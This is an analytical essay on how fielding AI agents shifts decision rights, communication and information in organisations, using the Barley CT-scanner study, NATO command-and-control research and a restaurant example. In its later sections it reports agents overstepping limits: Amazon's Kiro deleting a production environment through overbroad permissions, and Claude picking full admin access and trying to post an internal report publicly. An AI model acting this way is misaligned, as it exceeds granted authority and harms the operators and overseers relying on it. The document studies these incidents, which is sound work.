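# How fielding an AI agent changes decision rights, information flow and team performance when the technology stays the same

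## What changes when an agent is fielded and the technology stays the same

An AI agent is a system that pursues an assigned goal over several steps, choosing its own actions and using software tools. Fielding an agent means putting it into operational use after testing. An organisation that does so reorganises itself around the agent, often without meaning to. Some decisions pass to other people or to the agent, some conversations stop, and people know more or less than before. These changes can raise or lower the quality of the work even if the agent is identical to the one that passed its tests. Much of the vocabulary for these changes comes from research on military command. The effect is older than AI agents, and a well-documented instance comes from two hospitals in Massachusetts.

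The organisation researcher Stephen Barley studied the radiology departments of two hospitals, which he called Suburban and Urban, as they adopted identical computed tomography (CT) scanners. These scanners build cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. Barley observed doctors and technologists (the staff who operate imaging machines) before the scanners arrived and for nearly nine months afterwards. In *Technology as an occasion for structuring*, Barley (1986, reprinted 2007) reported that the two departments went through similar processes but still ended up with "divergent forms of organization". *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) retells the case phase by phase.

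Suburban started with one radiologist and two technologists who already knew CT, plus two technologists who did not. For three weeks, the technologists showed competence, the radiologist gave them more discretion, and they began to solve problems together. In the fourth week, five radiologists with no CT experience began to rotate through the unit. The technologists now had to teach them covertly, and the new radiologists asked the technologists what the scans showed. Anxious about making a serious mistake, the new radiologists grew hostile and blamed the technologists for equipment faults. They eventually withdrew to their office, and the technologists took over the routine decisions about how to produce a scan.

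At Urban, the doctors who knew CT were an experienced radiologist hired from outside and one of the hospital's own who had kept up with the literature. The eight technologists came from X-ray and other kinds of imaging. The doctors gave orders without reasons, contradicted themselves and took over the controls. The technologists saw no method in the orders, so they kept asking for more, which persuaded the doctors that the technologists were not trying to learn. After four weeks, the doctors stayed out of the scanning area to encourage independence, but the technologists followed them to their office with questions, and by the end of the sixth week the doctors were back. The technologists began to make an appreciable share of the operating decisions only after the four the doctors considered weakest had left and radiologists new to CT had arrived. Even then, the doctors stayed in the scanning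 area to guide the work.

The arrival of inexperienced radiologists drove the doctors out of the room at Suburban but led them to ask for help at Urban. The scanners were the same, so they cannot explain the difference. Black and colleagues attribute it mainly to relative expertise, meaning how much each occupation knew about running the machine compared with the other. In their simulation, built from Barley's data, the benefits of a new technology come fastest when that expertise is balanced. The simulation specifies the mechanism precisely but does not test it on new cases. Barley's comparison is also limited, because it covers only two departments, whose staff differed from the first day, and it tracks who made the decisions but not which hospital got more out of its scanner. *Same technology, different outcome* (Hunter, 2010), a re-analysis of Barley's data, calls his study the seminal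 one among several that found very different consequences from one technology in highly similar settings.

### From scanners to agents

Unlike a CT scanner, an AI agent can choose what to do next, so decisions can move to the machine as well as between the people around it. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue that even when the technology stays the same, fielding an agent changes who decides what, who exchanges information with whom and who knows what, and so affects how well people and agents perform together. Their setting is command and control (C2), a commander's exercise of authority and direction over forces to accomplish a mission.

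The claim is about the deployed system, the highest of three nested levels. The model is the AI system that interprets, reasons and selects actions. The agent is the model plus its scaffolding, which consists of a memory, a set of tools, and a control loop that calls the model repeatedly and breaks the task into parts. The deployed system is one or more agents together with the people who operate them and the organisation around them.

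One of their imagined scenarios makes the levels easier to tell apart. An agent maintains a shared picture of the sea and air around a group of warships, and chooses which radars, aircraft and allied reports to query. A test of the model could check whether it reads a single radar report correctly. A test of the agent would check whether a long chain of queries and updates yields an accurate picture. Neither test can show whether the officer coming on watch can tell a solid contact from a guess, or still calls the next ship to compare notes. Those are facts about the deployed system, which is one reason test results may not hold after fielding.

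Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen experts. They ran no experiments, and inferred the organisational shifts from what agents can do. The inference is plausible, but they did not measure how large the shifts are or how often they occur.

Armed forces are not waiting for such measurements. On 25 June 2026 the US military announced Agent Network, a programme of AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* (2026), it should speed up tasks that now require manual coordination across systems and teams. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* (2026), officials promise that the programme will undergo rigorous testing and that commanders will stay in charge of every decision. The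 promise about commanders covers formal authority, but does not specify who will talk to whom or who will know what.

### Three dimensions of an organisation

The three-part description that Richard and colleagues use goes back to *Understanding Command and Control* (Alberts and Hayes, 2006). Alberts and Hayes argued that official definitions of command and control (C2) describe the legal distribution of authority in traditional armed forces and are of little use for analysis. They proposed placing any organisation, military or civilian, in a space with three axes, which they called the C2 approach space.

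**Decision rights** determine who may decide what. A person holds a decision right if others accept their authority over a particular choice in particular circumstances. That acceptance may rest on law, role, habit or force of personality. Allocations range from one actor holding every right to everyone having an equal say in everything. In the restaurant, the head chef alone may have the right to take a dish off tonight's menu, or any cook who runs out of an ingredient may have it.

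The **pattern of interaction** is who exchanges information with whom, how often and through what channel. For example, waiters may talk to the cooks directly or pass every question through one person at the counter. Alberts and Hayes warn against reducing the pattern to a diagram of who is linked to whom, because it also matters whether people understand one another, whether they are willing to cooperate, and whether the medium lets them discuss a message or only receive it.

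The **distribution of information** is who has access to which information and who actually receives it. "Information" here includes understanding and knowledge. The distribution can range from a central store with strict access rules to a network in which everyone can reach everything. For example, the list of guests' allergies may be on the kitchen wall or in one waiter's notebook.

An agent can change all three. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that selects its own sources determines what information a commander can reason with, and they count that selection as a decision right. An agent that coordinates other agents mediates exchanges that staff used to handle themselves. An agent with a lasting memory gives the next operator context that earlier operators could not have passed on.

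Alberts and Hayes want to know where an organisation operates in this space, which may be far from where its rules place it. This gap is apparently common. In *Agility, Automation, and Autonomy*, Alberts (2017) writes that commanders and staffs usually believe their chosen approach is working as designed when they are using a different one, though the evidence is case studies and anecdote. Software agents make the gap easier to overlook. Designing an autonomous system involves delegating decision rights, as Alberts observes, but people generally do not think of software on a network in those terms, as they would of a robot. NATO researchers have since developed numerical measures for each axis, which make it possible to look for the gap.

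The axes also affect one another. Alberts and Hayes treat the allocation of decision rights as the most basic, because it shapes who interacts with whom, and the two together largely determine who knows what. They also allow for influence in the other direction. When a unit walks into an ambush, its commander acts on what is visible on the spot, without waiting for a new plan from headquarters, and reports afterwards. Decision rights have then moved to the commander. Some of this reverse influence also appeared at Suburban. The first radiologist had already granted the technologists some discretion, but they gained much more once they were working with doctors who knew less about CT than they did. Relations soured, and as the doctors retreated to their office, the technologists began to make the routine scanning decisions on their own. An organisation that monitors only its formal allocation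 of authority would notice such a shift late, if at all.

### What counts as unchanged technology

"The technology stays the same" means that the model version, the software around it (including its standing instructions) and the declared list of tools the agent may call do not change. An organisation can write these down and compare them with what it tested. What the agent has accumulated in its memory and what its users permit it to do fall partly inside this definition and partly outside it.

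The first change is in the agent's memory. In the warship scenario, the agent carries its picture of the situation from one watch to the next, and that picture mixes observations with the agent's own earlier inferences without marking which are which. This retained material affects how the agent behaves, and it was not there during testing. Yet nobody has altered the software, which is what would usually prompt a new round of tests. Wiping or freezing the memory would restore the tested condition, but the navy would lose the continuity it wanted from the agent. Richard and colleagues conclude that an agent that retains state is not the same test article from one week to the next. That seems right, and it means that accumulated memory changes the agent even when every entry in the configuration record still matches.

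Permissions also make it hard to separate the technology from how it is fielded. Suppose the restaurant fields an agent that orders supplies, and the owner raises its spending limit from £200 to £2,000. The code and tools stay the same, but the agent now decides on purchases that used to go to the chef. Richard and colleagues imagine a more serious case in which an agent proposes two transfers of military units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit that screens the main attacking force, an hour before that force goes into action. The software treats both as the same operation, but a commander would want to keep the second decision. An agent exercises whatever authority its tools allow, whether or not anyone expressly granted it.

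A changed permission is best treated as an organisational change, because a person has reallocated a decision right, while a newly connected tool is best treated as a change in the agent. Some events are both. When an allied nation connects its own agent to a coalition's coordinating system, the technical inventory and the understanding of who talks to whom both become out of date.

The central claim therefore has a strict and a loose version. In the strict version, reorganising the work changes performance even if the agent's memory and tool access stay exactly as they were in the test. The loose version allows memory to accumulate and permissions to widen, as long as nobody installs anything new. Barley's scanners learned nothing from their users, so they are a case of the strict version for decision rights, though not for performance. Much of what Richard and colleagues describe fits the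 loose version. Evidence for the loose version does not by itself support the strict one, because a change in behaviour may come from the agent's memory alone.

### Agent, environment or organisation

Suppose that in November the restaurant's agent starts ordering too much fish. The agent may have changed, because its supplier updated the model or because its memory is still full of summer orders. The environment may have changed, because the tourists have gone home and fewer guests want fish. Or the organisation may have changed, because a cook who used to check the list each evening and correct the agent's occasional over-ordering has stopped, since the list always seemed fine. The surplus looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ, so restoring an earlier version of the model would not make up for the missing evening check.

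Alberts and Hayes treat the environment separately, as a space of problems that differ in how fast the situation changes, how familiar it is and how well the available information meets the need. Different arrangements suit different problems. Centralised decisions work tolerably well when the situation is static and familiar, but become an impediment when it is neither. An arrangement can therefore turn from good to bad while its people and machines work as before. The environment can also trigger a change in the organisation, as the ambush does, so finding one kind of change does not rule out another.

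In practice, changes to decision rights and changes to the technology happen together. US Army Cyber Command, which operates and defends the Army's networks, has been building a workforce of agents since April 2026. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, told a conference in October that headquarters revisits daily and weekly what the agents may do on their own and what a human should check, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He said that for now a human remains in the loop for all of the work. The staff also retrain the agents when they find it necessary. The reviews adjust decision rights, retraining alters the agents, and attackers presumably change their methods too. If the command's defences improve over the coming year, any of these could be the reason. To separate their effects, the staff would need at least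 a dated record of each retraining and each change of permission, and preferably some periods in which they changed only one of the two.

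## How to measure decision rights, interaction and information in an organisation

Army Cyber Command can date each retraining of an agent because software has versions, but organisations have no equivalent. When the C2 approach space first appeared in 2006, it included no way to quantify its axes. The NATO research group SAS-085 later devised several. Alberts, Bernier and colleagues (2013), who took part in the group's work, describe the simplest set of measures in *C2 Approaches*.

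They used it with ELICIT, a computer exercise in which the members of an organisation try to work out the who, what, where and when of a terrorist attack. Each member receives some of the facts, all of them true, and nobody can solve the whole problem without facts that others hold. Members can send facts to one another or post them on shared websites. People can play ELICIT, but simulated participants filled every seat in the group's experiments, according to its final report, NATO's *C2 Agility*. The three measures, each running from 0 to 1, are:

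- Decision rights = people who exercise decision rights ÷ all people in the organisation
- Interaction = √(information transactions ÷ the largest number of transactions observed), where a transaction is a fact posted, fetched or sent
- Information = the share of the available facts that each person receives, averaged over everyone

A restaurant has 17 staff. If only the head chef decides what to buy, the figure for decision rights is 1/17, or 0.059. If the head chef and four others each decide for their own part of the business, it is 5/17, or 0.294. The owner then introduces an AI agent that proposes every order, and the five keep the right to refuse. After some weeks in which the proposals are nearly always fine, four of the five approve every one, and only the head chef still thinks about each order. The figure in practice has fallen to 0.059, while the figure based on the organisation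 chart is still 0.294.

The figure depends heavily on what counts as "exercising" a decision right. Someone who approves an order without reading it is not exercising one, but leaves the same log entry as someone who reads the order and agrees with it. To work out the figure, the owner would need other evidence, such as how long each person spends on an order or whether they catch an obvious mistake.

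For interaction, suppose the staff exchange 1,600 pieces of information in their busiest week and 400 in a quiet one. The quiet week scores √(400/1,600), or 0.5, so a quarter of the maximum traffic gives half the maximum score. The score also depends on the busiest period on record. If the agent starts posting stock updates all day and the record rises to 6,400, the same quiet week drops to 0.25, even though its traffic hasn't changed. Anyone comparing periods before and after an agent arrives should fix the maximum beforehand, and probably count human and machine messages separately.

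The information figure is an average, so it doesn't show who knows what. Suppose 20 facts bear on the week's purchases. If the five deciders receive all 20 and the other twelve people receive 5 each, the average share is 160/340, or 0.47. The average is the same in a second restaurant where the deciders receive only 8 each and the others receive 10, although its deciders are worse informed than its waiters.

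### Intended and actual positions

Together the three figures give an organisation's position in the C2 approach space. Its intended position follows from the organisation chart, the rules and the plan. Its actual position follows from what people do, including the informal ways they make decisions and pass things on. Alberts and colleagues calculated intended positions for four arrangements in one of the ELICIT experiments, known as ELICIT-IDA:

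| Arrangement | Decision rights | Interaction | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-conflicted hierarchy | 0.059 | 0.299 | 0.294 |
| Coordinated | 0.059 | 0.320 | 0.353 |
| Collaborative | 0.294 | 0.381 | 0.588 |
| Edge | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The values in the decision-rights column correspond to one, one, five and 17 decision-makers among 17 people. In the de-conflicted hierarchy, members divide the work to avoid interfering with one another. In the edge organisation, everyone may make decisions, contact anyone else and access all the information. The first two rows have the same figure for decision rights and differ only in how much people interact and what they know, so describing authority alone would not distinguish them.

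In the simulations, the actual positions differed from the intended ones. Organisations that shared facts only through the websites never reached the intended level of information, while those whose members also sent facts directly to one another almost always exceeded it. Alberts and colleagues point out that exceeding a plan is not necessarily good or bad. People may be sharing more because something unexpected has happened and the extra exchange helps, or they may be undisciplined.

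The gaps between intended and actual interaction may come partly from a change of formula, because the researchers calculated intended interaction from how connected the members were meant to be and actual interaction from the number of transactions. More importantly for AI agents, NATO notes that decision rights stayed fixed in every run. The simulated organisations could lose messages and miss facts, but their members could not start approving things unread, as the restaurant's staff did. The experiments therefore support the claim that interaction and information drift from their intended values under stress, but they offer no evidence about decision rights. The technologists at Suburban, who gradually took over the routine scanning decisions, are a better case for that.

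### Whether balance improves performance

Measuring an organisation's position is useful only if some positions work better than others. Earlier NATO work drew the arrangements as regions along the diagonal of a cube, from the corner with the fewest deciders, exchanges and shared facts to the corner with the most of all three. The diagonal represents balance, in that people with a decision to make should be able to reach the colleagues and facts they need without much unneeded communication. An organisation that distributes decisions widely but shares few facts is off the diagonal.

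Alberts and colleagues sorted the ELICIT-IDA runs by their distance from this line. NATO reports that runs within 0.05 of it achieved on average 82% of the maximum effectiveness, and the rest achieved 36%. The two groups' average distances from the line were only 0.02 and 0.09. The maximum is the best score that the same arrangement achieved in any run, so a hierarchy is compared only with other hierarchies.

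The finding is weaker than it looks because the researchers used their results to draw the line. They could not use the cube's geometric diagonal, since 0.4 on one scale has no particular relation to 0.4 on another. The intended position of the collaborative organisation, for example, lies about 0.21 from that diagonal, roughly four times the cut-off. They had planned to draw the line through the intended positions, which they expected to perform best. When those did not, they drew it through the positions of the most effective runs of each arrangement, averaging where several tied. A run close to the line is therefore close to runs already known to have gone well, and part of the gap between 82% and 36% comes from this choice of line.

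The result shows that successful runs clustered, since distance from the line would have predicted little if they had been scattered across the space or surrounded by bad ones. It doesn't establish that balance made them succeed. The runs also differed in how badly the network was damaged and how much irrelevant information circulated, and a damaged network both shifts an organisation's position and makes the problem harder to solve. A fairer test would draw the line from half the runs and see how well it predicts the other half, or test it on a different simulator. NATO lists ELICIT-IDA as the only one of its six experiments to support the diagonal hypothesis.

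### Changing only the arrangement

A more direct approach is to give different arrangements the same work under the same conditions. In ELICIT-IDA, each arrangement faced 108 combinations of task, noise and network damage. On a scale where 1 means complete success in all of them, the hierarchy scored 0.06, the coordinated organisation 0.10, the collaborative one 0.26 and the edge organisation 0.55. The differences are large, but effectiveness depended partly on how many individuals solved the problem, which favours any arrangement that spreads facts widely, even though some work doesn't require everyone to know them.

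Adaptive Architectures for Command and Control (A2C2), a series of experiments funded by the US Office of Naval Research, used teams of people. *Assessments of Simulated Performance of Alternative Architectures for Command and Control* (Hocevar, Kemple and colleagues, 1999) describes the fourth experiment. Fifty-four officers played commanders of a task force that had to land on two beaches and capture an airport and a port. The researchers kept the mission and the simulator the same and varied who controlled which ships, aircraft and troops. In the traditional structure, six commanders mostly controlled different kinds of force, so many tasks needed several commanders at once. A mathematical model produced two alternatives, one for six commanders and one for four, which grouped the forces by task and so reduced the need to coordinate. Each team was due to try two of the three structures.

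The model's six-commander structure did best on the seven main tasks, which the teams knew about in advance. Its average accuracy was 91%, against 84% for the traditional structure and 80% for the four-commander one. The traditional structure did best on enemy missile sites that appeared at unpredictable moments. Neither result is firm, and each structure had only 10 to 14 runs, even counting training runs. If the structures were equally good, a difference as large as the one on the main tasks would occur by chance about 8 times in 100. The evidence for a difference on the missile sites was weaker still.

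Two other differences were clearer. Teams started with a strength score of 100 and lost points when they took hits, collided or attacked with too little force. The model's six-commander structure averaged 85.7 and the traditional one, with the same number of people, averaged 82.0. Enemy forces also got through about 11 times per run against the four-commander teams and about 6 times against the others. The four-commander teams had two fewer people to do the same work, so this second difference may reflect workload more than who controlled what.

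An earlier experiment in the series showed how hard it is to choose a structure using a model alone. All nine teams preferred the traditional structure to the model's alternatives, and it outperformed the four-commander structure that the model had predicted would do better. The officers argued that having to coordinate kept every commander attentive to the whole mission. Hocevar and colleagues also mention two other possible explanations: the training had not prepared people for the new structure, and the new structure left fewer people to do the work.

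The best arrangement also depends on the mission. *When Do Organizations Need to Change (Part I)?* (Diedrich, Entin and colleagues, 2003) reports a later A2C2 experiment that compared a functional structure, with work divided by type of task, and a divisional one, with work divided by area. The experiment included missions designed to suit each structure. When structure and mission did not match, teams communicated more, felt busier and performed worse.

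*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled comparison, using teams of AI agents. Each team had five language-model agents: a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager. The teams wrote business reports on 43 gaming laptops, using the laptops' specifications and customer reviews. A hierarchical team and a flat team each wrote one report on every laptop, with the same models in the same roles. The manager in the hierarchical team could reject work and make the responsible agent redo it, at most twice per report, while the manager in the flat team could only comment.

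A panel of five language models rated the flat teams' reports 4.72 out of 5 for utility on average, and the hierarchical teams' 4.62. The flat teams' reports also scored slightly higher for clarity, though that result depended on which judges were included. Both kinds of team got the laptops' specifications almost entirely right. The hierarchical teams processed 51.5% more text.

The drafts show that the gap came from revision. The hierarchical writer's first draft was statistically indistinguishable from the flat team's report in length, vocabulary and hedging. When the manager sent work back, the writer typically kept most of the draft and added qualifications such as "may" and "could", which the judges apparently read as padding. Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's power to demand revisions is useful when the manager can check the work against something, and harmful when the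 manager can only offer an opinion. The experiment supports the claim about harm better than the claim about usefulness, because the only part of the task that anyone could check had almost nothing to correct.

The effect is also small and may partly reflect the judges' taste. Some of the added hedging could have been justified. Two human raters compared 20 pairs of reports and often disagreed with each other. Excluding ties, they preferred the flat team's report in about half of their choices (21 of 39).

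The two kinds of team also differed by slightly more than one authority link. The hierarchical manager read all the accumulated work after every step, while the flat manager read only the latest piece, so the distribution of information changed along with decision rights. The researchers granted or withheld authority by changing the manager's instructions, so if standing instructions count as part of the technology, only the other four agents stayed strictly the same. This problem will recur in any team made up entirely of software, because the organisation's rules are part of the program.

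Even so, the experiment shows how a team's actual position can differ from its intended one. In 11 of the 43 hierarchical runs, the manager never used its authority, so those teams were flat in practice. Their reports were no worse than the flat teams' reports on the same laptops. This is only weak evidence that authority has to be used before it affects the result, because the manager chose which runs to leave alone, presumably those where the work already looked good.

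### What counting misses

All three ELICIT measures are counts, and Alberts and colleagues acknowledge that some decisions, interactions and pieces of information are more valuable than others. In the restaurant, the fall from 0.294 to 0.059 would matter little if the four people who stopped checking bought napkins and cleaning supplies. But if they were responsible for £9,000 of the £10,000 the restaurant spends each week, the agent would in effect decide 90% of the spending, and the fall would matter a great deal.

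One remedy is to count decisions instead of people. IMAGE, a Canadian simulator that SAS-085 also used, divided the number of decisions allocated to the whole group by the number of possible decisions. An organisation could also weight each decision by the money or risk involved, though someone would have to choose the weights. Figures from different formulas are not comparable, so a 0.3 from IMAGE and a 0.3 from ELICIT do not show that two organisations are similar.

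Interaction is the hardest of the three to interpret, because people may communicate more when things are going badly. The mismatched A2C2 teams did so. A similar pattern appeared when NATO combined its six simulation experiments and fitted an equation to the results:

Agility = 0.030 + 0.460 × decision rights − 0.269 × interaction + 0.274 × information

Agility here is the proportion of the tested circumstances in which an organisation succeeded. In the equation, having five deciders among 17 members instead of one is associated with an increase in agility of about 11 percentage points, if interaction and information stay the same. More interaction is associated with lower agility. NATO attributes this partly to members trying other channels when the network failed, which multiplied messages in runs that were already going badly, and partly to the delay and extra work that messages cause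 beyond a certain point. It also calls its interaction measures relatively immature, because they record how often members exchange something but not how good the exchange is.

The equation is too weakly supported to guide a reorganisation, because it rests on 21 data points from simulators that each used their own formulas, and only the figure for decision rights is statistically reliable. It is still a reason not to treat a rise in message traffic after an agent arrives as proof that people are working together more closely.

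Counting only people also leaves out any software that makes decisions. The restaurant's figure of 0.059 reflects the four people who have stopped deciding, but not the agent that has taken over from them. In 2017, Alberts proposed treating software agents and robots as holders of decision rights alongside people. A description of each holder's autonomy would cover which decisions it may make, and whether and how anyone can override it. Commanders would then set an agent's autonomy explicitly when they design the organisation, as they do for a subordinate, and could adjust it as circumstances change.

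An override also depends on the other two dimensions, because whoever holds it must follow what is happening and receive enough information to judge when to step in. If the restaurant's bar manager may cancel an order but sees it only when the delivery arrives, the manager can't use the override in time. Under Alberts's proposal, the record would therefore include how the holder follows events and what information they receive, along with their name and permission.

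If the agent is included in the ELICIT ratio, its decisions need to be described as well as counted. The head chef and the agent both decide, so the ratio becomes 2/18, or 0.111. This gives the agent the same weight as the chef, even though the agent decides four people's orders. If the owner replaced it with five cooperating agents that did the same job, and counted each one, the ratio would rise to 6/22, or 0.273. That is close to the original 0.294, but four of the five people would still decide nothing. Separate ratios for people and software would keep added agents from hiding this.

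Alberts also called for a classification of decisions that would apply to both. It would separate simple decisions, where the options are given, from complex ones, where someone must first work out the options, and it would account for how uncertain the situation is. He did not supply the full classification. An agent that picks one of three approved fish suppliers makes a simple decision, while one that rewrites the evening's menu after a failed delivery makes a complex one. Even a measure that counted decisions instead of people would count each of these as one decision.

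## How decisions pass to an agent without anyone assigning them

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The four people at the restaurant who stopped reading the agent's orders kept formal authority over their purchases, since they could still refuse any order, but real authority passed to the software. Aghion and Tirole's economic analysis concerns people, such as executives who approve whatever projects their divisions put forward. Their explanation doesn't depend on anyone being lazy, and much of it also applies to AI agents.

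### Why the better-informed party ends up deciding

In their economic model, a superior and a subordinate choose at most one of several projects. (Economists call the subordinate "the agent", which here does not mean an AI.) The projects look alike at first and some would turn out badly, so neither person would pick one blindly. Each can investigate, which reveals either what every project is worth or nothing. If the superior learns what the projects are worth, she picks her favourite, whatever the subordinate proposes. If only the subordinate learns this, he proposes his favourite. She accepts it because she would otherwise have to choose blindly or do nothing, and his favourite is worth something to her on average as long as their interests overlap.

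The superior also chooses how hard to investigate. What she gains by knowing the facts is:

Gain from checking = B × (1 − α × e)

Here B is the value to her of her favourite project, and e is the chance that the subordinate has learned the facts. His favourite project is worth α × B to her on average, so α measures how far their interests coincide. She gains less by checking a subordinate who is well informed and wants much the same things.

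Suppose the best possible fish order is worth £100 a week to the restaurant, and properly checking the agent's proposal takes £15 worth of the head chef's time. When the agent is new, the chef guesses that it finds a good order 90% of the time, and that its good orders are worth 80% as much as the best one. By these guesses, checking gains £28, which is more than the £15 it costs, so the chef checks. After some months of good fish, the chef raises the two guesses to 98% and 95%. Checking now gains only £6.90, so the chef stops. The decision has passed to the agent because the chef's opinion of it changed, though the agent itself may be the same as on its first day.

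In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior knows how closely the subordinate's interests match their own. The chef has to infer this from past orders, and good orders in summer are weak evidence about winter. If the chef overestimates the match, the restaurant may lose money for a long time before anyone notices, because the chef has stopped making the checks that would reveal the error.

Parts of the economic model fit software less well. In the model, a subordinate works harder to find good proposals when he expects them to survive, so a superior can benefit from losing control. Overruling an agent doesn't reduce its effort, so a manager who stops checking saves time but presumably gets no extra effort in return. The case for accepting proposals also assumes that even the worst of them would be harmless. Aghion and Tirole point out that if some could cause a loss, an uninformed superior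 can withhold approval until the subordinate produces verifiable evidence that a proposal is not one of these. Many AI agents can delete files or spend money, so the theory does not support approving whatever they propose.

### Five routes

Aghion and Tirole's superior does her own research. People who work with an AI agent often learn the facts through the agent, and the agent can act as well as propose, which gives real authority more ways to move. The restaurant could meet five of them:

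| Route | Input | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources | The chef asks which fish to buy | The agent consults two of six price lists | The chef compares prices from only two suppliers |
| Filtering options | Forty possible orders | The agent shows the best three by its own ranking | The chef never considers the other 37 |
| Inheriting permissions | The owner's login for a supplier's website | The agent uses it to cancel a standing contract | The agent has made a decision that belonged to the owner |
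| Reordering priorities | An instruction to keep the kitchen stocked, then a failed delivery | The agent moves money from wine to fish | The bar loses part of its budget, though no manager chose to cut it |
| Approval by habit | Months of sensible proposals | A buyer approves the next one unread | The agent's choice stands, good or bad |

On the first two routes the chef may still think hard about every order, so the decision-rights ratio doesn't move.

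Richard and colleagues illustrate several of these routes with hypothetical military scenarios. The warship agent, for example, chooses its sources according to where it judges its own picture to have gaps, so in effect it sets the scope of its own search, although no one has ordered that it should. A captain can examine the resulting picture carefully and still see only what the agent chose to look for.

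Something similar may have happened at Amazon. After several outages on its retail website in early 2026, the company said that only one involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, according to the company's statement as quoted by Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. The engineer had the right to make the decision and made it, but the agent's reading of the wiki shaped what the engineer did. It is unclear from the explanation whether the agent had a more current source available.

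Aghion and Tirole's theory already allows for filtering, since the subordinate can pass on any subset of his findings. A right to refuse gives little protection against this. The chef can reject all three orders on the screen, but can't choose a fourth without knowing it exists. The harm depends on what the agent leaves out, and the chef loses very little if the 37 missing orders are nearly identical to the three on the screen.

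The US military's Agent Network is meant to present commanders with options, and it could work in this way even if commanders make every final choice. In a scenario from Richard and colleagues, an agent plans a campaign, and its earlier options influence its later ones. Two staffs who gave it the same problem could therefore receive different sets of options, so what a commander gets to choose from would depend partly on chance.

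### Permissions that come with the user's account

An agent that works through someone's account may be able to do whatever the account allows. In mid-December 2025, customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), could not use one system for 13 hours after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes. Kiro had decided to delete the environment and recreate it, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard. The Decoder, drawing on the same report, adds that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions, with no peer review.

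Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that an account can use), and says any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The company says the interruption affected only a service for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 geographic regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless users configure it otherwise.

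The two accounts are compatible on the permissions the agent used, which came from an engineer's role and went further than people at AWS had expected. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment, but it is harder to say whether one would have. People often leave excess permissions unused because they don't know about them or see no reason to try them, while an agent looking for any way to finish its task may find a use for them.

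Anthropic makes the AI model Claude and a coding agent called Claude Code. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives two examples from inside the company. An employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped Claude both times.

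After the December incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live production systems. On paper at least, this reallocates a decision right, because an engineer now needs a colleague's agreement. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent. A later change is disputed. Fortune (2026) reported an email in which a senior vice president called for more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes to the retail site. Amazon told the magazine that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools.

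People can also grant an agent more authority than they realise. Users of Claude Code can write rules that let it run certain commands without asking, and by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one. A few of these rules allow every command. Many more allow anything that runs through a programming language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent in practice. A user may think such a rule approves only a tool, but it approves any action the agent can write as a program.

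Richard and colleagues describe how an agent's authority could grow in a military headquarters without anyone assigning it. Their example is an agent that proposes transfers. When new units come under the commander, the agent includes them in its picture and starts making recommendations about them too. Staff could list every unit and data feed the agent uses, but not every transfer it might put together from them. A list of permitted tools is therefore a poor guide to the decisions an agent can make. The commander would need to define some decisions by their consequences, for example by reserving the decision on any transfer that exposes the main force shortly before an attack.

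### Priorities that change with the situation

In another of their scenarios, an agent coordinates the strategic, operational and tactical levels of a campaign. It turns broad objectives into specific guidance, assigns resources, and adjusts both as events unfold, without waiting for any level to ask. Richard and colleagues separate command, which sets the intent and the starting conditions, from control, which modifies those conditions as the situation changes. The commander still sets the intent, but reordering priorities is a form of control, and it passes to the agent by default.

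Suppose the agent moves fuel from units in the north to units in the south. New intelligence may justify the move, or the agent may have misread what the commander wanted, but the instruction looks the same either way. Units lower in the chain of command then change their own tasks, so a misreading can spread through several levels before anyone questions it.

Commanders routinely give human subordinates this kind of latitude and want them to use it, and an organisation may want the same from an agent. But an officer's colleagues usually know roughly how much latitude the officer has, and can ask why the priorities changed. People seldom think of software as having latitude, as Alberts observed, so they may never decide how much it should have.

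The evidence for this route is thinner than for inherited permissions. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which agents gradually departed from their assigned goals under pressure or over long tasks, but acknowledge that findings from outside command and control have not been tested within it. A departure from the goal also does not show that real authority has moved, since a commander who notices the new priorities in time and can reverse them still has that authority.

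### Approval by habit

In the scenario about transfers between units, an officer approves or rejects each proposal. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise when an agent becomes more reliable, but also when approving becomes routine, and can rise further when officers lack time to check. Once officers approve almost everything, the agent effectively makes the decisions, so Richard and colleagues want organisations to record each rejection and the reason for it.

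Unlike a person who approves by habit, the chef who stopped checking the fish had weighed the effort of checking against the likely gain. Their approval records look the same until the agent proposes something harmful. Someone who has thought about the risk will probably still look closely at a proposal to cancel the restaurant's insurance, while someone acting from habit may approve it like any other.

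The most detailed figures on approval come from software work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws partly on usage data from Claude Code, which at the time asked for permission before each action by default. Users could turn on full automatic approval instead, and could interrupt the agent while it worked. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted) among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

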